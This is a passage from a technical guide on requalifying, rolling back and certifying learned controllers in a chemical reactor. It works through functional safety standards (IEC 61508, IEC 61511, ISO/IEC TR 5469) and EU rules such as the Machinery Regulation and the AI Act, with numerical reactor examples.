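| Retrained network | proof of the old network, closed-loop searches and fault tests, operating hours | plant model, proof of the fixed rule, guarantee for the bounded correction, backup's region |
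| New valve, with b at 0.7 | safety filter's predictions, fault detector's model, any learned range for b that excludes 0.7, operating hours | 3-degree proof of the fixed rule, any network proof that covers b = 0.7 |
| Operation at 190 °C, with the factor 1.1 rising to 1.15 | every proof that used 1.1, backup's region, simulations of the old reaction | wiring and timing tests, code checks that don't involve the reaction |

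A stronger valve can cause problems even though it helps the fixed rule. At a deviation of 6.36 degrees, the old filter barely allows the least-cooling command of +4, because it predicts the tank will reach at most 10 degrees. With b at 0.7, the tank can reach 10.8 and trip the shutdown. The fault detector's residual is also off by 0.72 at a command of −3.6, which can cause false alarms or hide a disturbance in the opposite direction.

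At 190 °C, the fixed rule still keeps a healthy tank within 3 degrees, but the loss of valve strength it can tolerate falls from 28% to 19%. Full cooling can hold the tank only up to 6.7 degrees, so a backup with a proved region of 10 degrees no longer provides the protection its engineers claimed.

In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) propose extra steps for the rare cases in which AI becomes part of a safety function, which they say existing functional safety standards don't cover. Staff monitor the inputs and outputs for drift, decide whether to retrain, and return to the appropriate earlier phase of the work. In their design, a human supervises an updating component, which supplies a replacement only after retraining and re-verification. The same principle suits an ordinary control loop.

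A requalification could run as follows:

1. Record the change, including the software version, training data, parts and operating limits.
2. List the assumptions behind every proof, filter, alarm and test, and mark those that the change affects. Treat any assumption that nobody can check as affected.
3. Measure the plant again, using small test moves, if a part or operating point has changed.
4. Repeat the affected proofs and tests. Start the search with the worst cases found for earlier versions, since a new version may repeat old mistakes.
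5. Choose where to re-enter commissioning. A retrained network starts with replay. An unchanged network with a new valve can start by running alongside, if its proof covers that valve. At a new operating temperature, no useful records exist yet, so simulation has to replace replay and early operation needs tighter limits.
6. Restart the count of failure-free hours. Use the old record only through an explicit argument, such as a justified value of φ.

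### Rolling back

A rollback should restore the old network together with its gains, filter model, alarm thresholds and limits, because mixing old and new versions creates a controller that nobody has tested. Engineers should also check the old controller's internal state before switching back to it. If its integral term has been accumulating error while another controller ran the plant, the valve may jump when the old controller takes over. Engineers should set that term so that the old controller's first command matches the outgoing controller's last command, or differs from it by no more than a step size they have checked.

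A restored version must also suit the plant as it is now. Suppose engineers fit a valve that raises b to 1.8 and lower the controller gain from 1.25 to 0.9. If a later update fails and software automatically restores the gain of 1.25, the loop becomes unstable. Engineers should therefore store each version with its proved environment range, and the rollback program should reject any version whose range excludes the latest measurements. If no stored version qualifies, the plant must switch to its backup or shut down safely.

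The rollback must finish before the tank leaves the region from which the restored controller version can recover. Engineers should rehearse it on the hardware-in-the-loop rig and again during planned maintenance, starting with the tank hot and one sensor missing. If a loop can cross its limit in one step, the frozen reference version must already be running.

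## Meet the safety standards and the law

Whether this requalification is required depends mainly on whether the changed component belongs to a safety function. The plant's owner has a lot of freedom in how to test a network that only adjusts the reactor's setpoint, but safety standards cover a network that decides when to shut the reactor down, and European law may require an outside assessor for it.

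### Control functions and safety functions

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The reactor's shutdown at 10 degrees above the setpoint is therefore a safety function. Its temperature loop is normally a basic control function, because its purpose is to make good product.

The safety system has to stay separate from the learned program even in how its limits are set. The reactor's setpoint is 180 °C, so the shutdown limit should be a fixed 190 °C. If the shutdown system instead set the limit 10 degrees above the current setpoint, a learned optimiser that raised the setpoint to 185 °C would also raise the limit to 195 °C. It would then be changing a safety function without anyone having decided that it should.

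Process plants usually follow IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to their safety instrumented systems. Under it, these systems should be independent enough of the basic control system that one fault does not disable both. Engineers also can't claim that the basic control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of 10, or that its dangerous failures happen less often than once in 100,000 hours, about 11 years. A stability proof for a learned controller therefore can't justify weakening the shutdown system by more than these limits allow, unless the whole control system meets the safety standard.

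### What TR 5469 covers

The main international document on AI and functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC say it was needed because mature safety standards did not deal with AI, and some prohibited it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, recommends against AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

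Most learned controllers in plants belong to the second situation. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe the protective designs in the draft of TR 5469. One is a conventional backup, which corresponds to the Simplex backup. Another is a supervisor that confines the learned part to safe actions, which corresponds to the safety filter. Where neither is possible, the alternative in the draft is to have several learned components vote, preferably ones built by different teams with different data and sensors. Voting is probably the weakest of these designs for a plant, because networks trained on the same simulator will all miss a valve delay that the simulator leaves out.

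TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels. The reactor examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Reactor example | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | in the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | a network that triggers the shutdown | no |
| A2 | in the safety-related system, without automated decisions | a network that diagnoses the shutdown valve | no |
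| B1 | used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | a program that generates the shutdown logic | no |
| B2 | used only in development, without automated decisions | a program that suggests test cases | no |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | a learned controller that could cause more shutdowns | no |
| D | outside the safety function, with no effect on it | a learned optimiser behind proved limits | possible |

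Level C matters most for adaptive control. Its example is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act. Almost any temperature controller can do that, so a learned controller does not qualify for level D merely because the shutdown system is separate. Level D also requires the AI to be segregated and its behaviour controlled well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

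### Technology classes

The second part of the scheme classifies AI by whether engineers can develop and review it with existing safety standards. In class I, they can. In class II, the standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, the standards are insufficient and no known set of additional methods achieves that reduction.

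The class therefore depends on what engineers can show about the software, and different parts of one product can belong to different classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which adopts TR 5469 unchanged, gives the example of a neural network whose C++ libraries are class I but whose trained model is more likely class II or III. The reactor's two-unit network could be class I, since it reproduces a one-line formula exactly. A larger network could be class II if a verifier can check it over the whole environment range. If nobody can verify it or find another adequate argument for it, it belongs in class III.

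For class II, TR 5469 divides the AI system into acquiring data, learning from it, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage engineers choose the properties they need, find methods that address them, and set acceptance criteria. For a reactor network, one property is robustness to valve wear. The method could be a Lyapunov verifier, and the criterion a completed proof for every b from 0.35 to 1. The data stage needs its own criterion, such as that the records include a heat wave and a cooler cleaning.

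Combining the two parts of the scheme gives the following results:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | existing safety concepts | existing concepts plus additional requirements | no adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | existing safety concepts | existing safety concepts | existing safety concepts |

An opaque learned controller that can increase the number of shutdowns therefore has no recognised route at level C. Its engineers can make it easier to verify, which may move it to class II. Alternatively, they can restrict its behaviour so that it can't affect the shutdown function, which moves it to level D. The second option is usually easier because they don't have to understand the network. TR 5469 presents this table only as an example, so an assessor can accept a different argument.

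In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a working group of the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology takes a similar view of the missing methods and advises using alternative safety arguments to close the gap. It recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty is high, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

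### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC is adding these classes to its basic safety standard. The draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The scope of Part 1 neither includes nor expressly excludes class III software. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore offer a computer with a SIL 3 rating and run a class III network on it. The rating would apply to the computer's circuits, so it would not be evidence about the network's decisions.

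The draft of Part 3, which covers software, leaves unclear whether the standard applies to classes II and III. The scope that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment applies the standard to class I and then lists classes II and III without a verb. The safer reading is that no one can claim conformity for class III software, because Part 1 requires a demonstration that the software meets every relevant requirement, and neither draft scope identifies a set of requirements for class III.

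Neither the new edition nor TS 22440 appears to be finished as of early October 2026, and the published dates are inconsistent:

| Document | Latest status listed |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, Part 1 | close of final voting on 13 November 2026; still in development |
| IEC 61508, Part 3 | registered for formal approval on 1 June 2026 |
| TS 22440, Part 3 (examples) | committee draft; comments closed on 11 April 2026 |

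The first row comes from a listing of the text as IEC (2026), and the other two come from the Albanian and Serbian standards bodies' entries for IEC and ISO/IEC projects. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition, which is consistent with the voting date. The same page gives early 2026 as the expected date for the committee draft for vote, but IEC circulated that draft on 14 February 2025. The 2010 edition remains the published one. An engineer should check the IEC and ISO catalogues before citing either new document in a contract.

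The new edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II software. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the project, Part 1 of TS 22440 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. If the new edition comes out first, engineers with class II software will have to wait for TS 22440 or justify their own additional requirements.

### The Machinery Regulation

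The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" to involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products), rather than just declare that the components comply. The same applies to machinery with such a safety system built in, but only for that system.

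The Regulation also restricts what a machine may learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions, and the machine may not change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. In control terms, this means someone must establish a safe set of parameters before the machine starts adjusting them.

The Regulation is less clear about a network that was trained on data but no longer changes. Its recitals exclude software that can't learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network can't evolve, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense. A manufacturer who wants to use one in a safety function should get a notified body's view early.

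A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also call for new protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machinery. If a factory installs a learned controller that makes a robot move faster, and the robot's safety system then needs a new light barrier, the factory would probably legally become the manufacturer. Retraining that the original manufacturer planned and assessed would not have this effect.

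A chemical reactor's stirrer may be a machine in this sense, but the reactor as a whole usually is not. The vessel may instead come under the EU's pressure equipment rules.

### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The EU AI Act (2024/1689) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. In the Act as adopted, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I and that product needs third-party assessment. Those laws included the ones on machinery and pressure equipment. Annex III separately covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

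The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the AI Act's duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The Machinery Regulation therefore applies about a year and a half before the AI Act's duties for products. The amended Annex I determines which parts of the AI Act apply directly to a machine, so an assessor should read it before assuming that the machine must satisfy both laws in full.

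The high-risk duties include risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and robustness, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. It also allows some learning in service. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specifies them in advance and includes them in the initial conformity assessment. A gain that may move only between 1.24 and 1.33, no faster than a stated rate, would fit this rule well. Unrestricted online learning would not, because the provider can't say in advance what will change.

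### Security agencies on fallback and human control

In December 2025, the US cyber-security agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The principles have no legal force of their own. The agencies want people to stay responsible for decisions that affect safety, and they want plants to be able to safely continue or stop when the AI fails. They also warn against relying on large language models for safety decisions.

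In the reactor, an operator would be too slow to be the only fallback, but can still decide whether the learned part runs.

IEC's draft also requires the hazard analysis to consider malicious and unauthorised actions. For a setpoint optimiser, the obvious target is the code that limits its setpoint changes. If an intruder raised the permitted shift from 0.4 to 4 degrees, the healthy tank could settle 6.8 degrees too hot under a constant disturbance of 1, even with no fault in the optimiser. The limit should therefore be in a controller that no one can reprogram through the optimiser's network connection.

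### A setpoint optimiser with an untouched shutdown system

Suppose an RL optimiser may shift the reactor's setpoint by up to 0.4 degrees, and the shutdown temperature stays fixed at 190 °C. In the healthy plant, the tank never gets more than about 2.5 degrees too hot, so the optimiser can't cause a shutdown.

When a worn valve has lost 40% of its strength and there is a constant disturbance of 0.85, the ordinary rule holds the tank about 3.3 degrees too hot, which is outside its specification but far from shutdown. If the optimiser has also raised the setpoint by 0.4 degrees, the valve reaches its limit and the temperature runs away, passing 190 °C after about 50 steps. The optimiser has then affected how often the safety system must act, so it belongs at level C, where TR 5469's example table rules out learning in service.

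The engineer can fix this with a few lines of code that cancel the shift when the fault detector's residual exceeds 1. In this run the alarm comes at the third step, when the tank is only 2.3 degrees too hot. As long as the residual stays at or below 1, a tank that starts at its setpoint can't get more than 2.5 degrees too hot, whatever the valve's condition. This assumes the thermometer is accurate, so the detector needs a second one. With these additions, there is a good argument for level D, and the optimiser could keep learning.

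European law is unlikely to require assessment by a notified body just because this optimiser learns, since the optimiser performs no safety function. But the AI Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property. The proof that supports level D also helps to show that the optimiser is not a safety component in this sense.

### A learned component inside the shutdown function

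Suppose a network replaces the fixed limit and decides from several sensors when a runaway is beginning. This use is level A1, so the network has to stay frozen in service. If the network is class II, it has to meet the additional requirements and have evidence for the function's safety integrity level, and the engineers have to requalify it after retraining. If it is class III, there is no recognised route to compliance.

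A notified body must assess the network if it is a self-evolving safety component of machinery. If it protects a pressure vessel, the pressure equipment rules may also require third-party assessment, which could make the network high-risk under the AI Act.

A better design keeps the fixed limit and lets the network only trigger earlier shutdowns. If the network misses a runaway, the conventional system still acts at 190 °C. The network probably moves to level C, which includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. It still can't learn in service at that level. It can also still cause needless shutdowns. At one reading per second, a false alarm on one reading in a million would stop the plant about every 12 days.

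### Do the rules block useful adaptation?

One can reasonably argue that a rule meant to preserve safety evidence could make a plant less safe. A frozen network can become less accurate as the plant changes, even while its paperwork remains in order. If each new version takes months to approve, the plant may keep using an outdated one.

The rules mainly restrict where adaptation happens. An optimiser at level D can learn every day. A network in the shutdown function can also improve, as long as engineers retrain it offline and approve the new version before it goes into use. ISO and IEC object to continuous learning because it moves the function away from the behaviour that engineers tested. This objection is very strong for a function that may act once a year, because a new version could be in use for years before anyone saw whether it worked in the plant.

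The reply is weaker at level C. The example table treats a gain that moves within a proved range the same as a network that may change all its weights, although a proof covers every value the gain can take. Engineers can sometimes reach level D by adding limits, as with the setpoint optimiser. But some useful controllers will always have a small effect on how often the plant shuts down, and a blanket ban on learning in service seems too strict for them. TS 22440 would be more useful if it allowed adaptation at level C when one proof covers every permitted parameter value and fixed code enforces the range.
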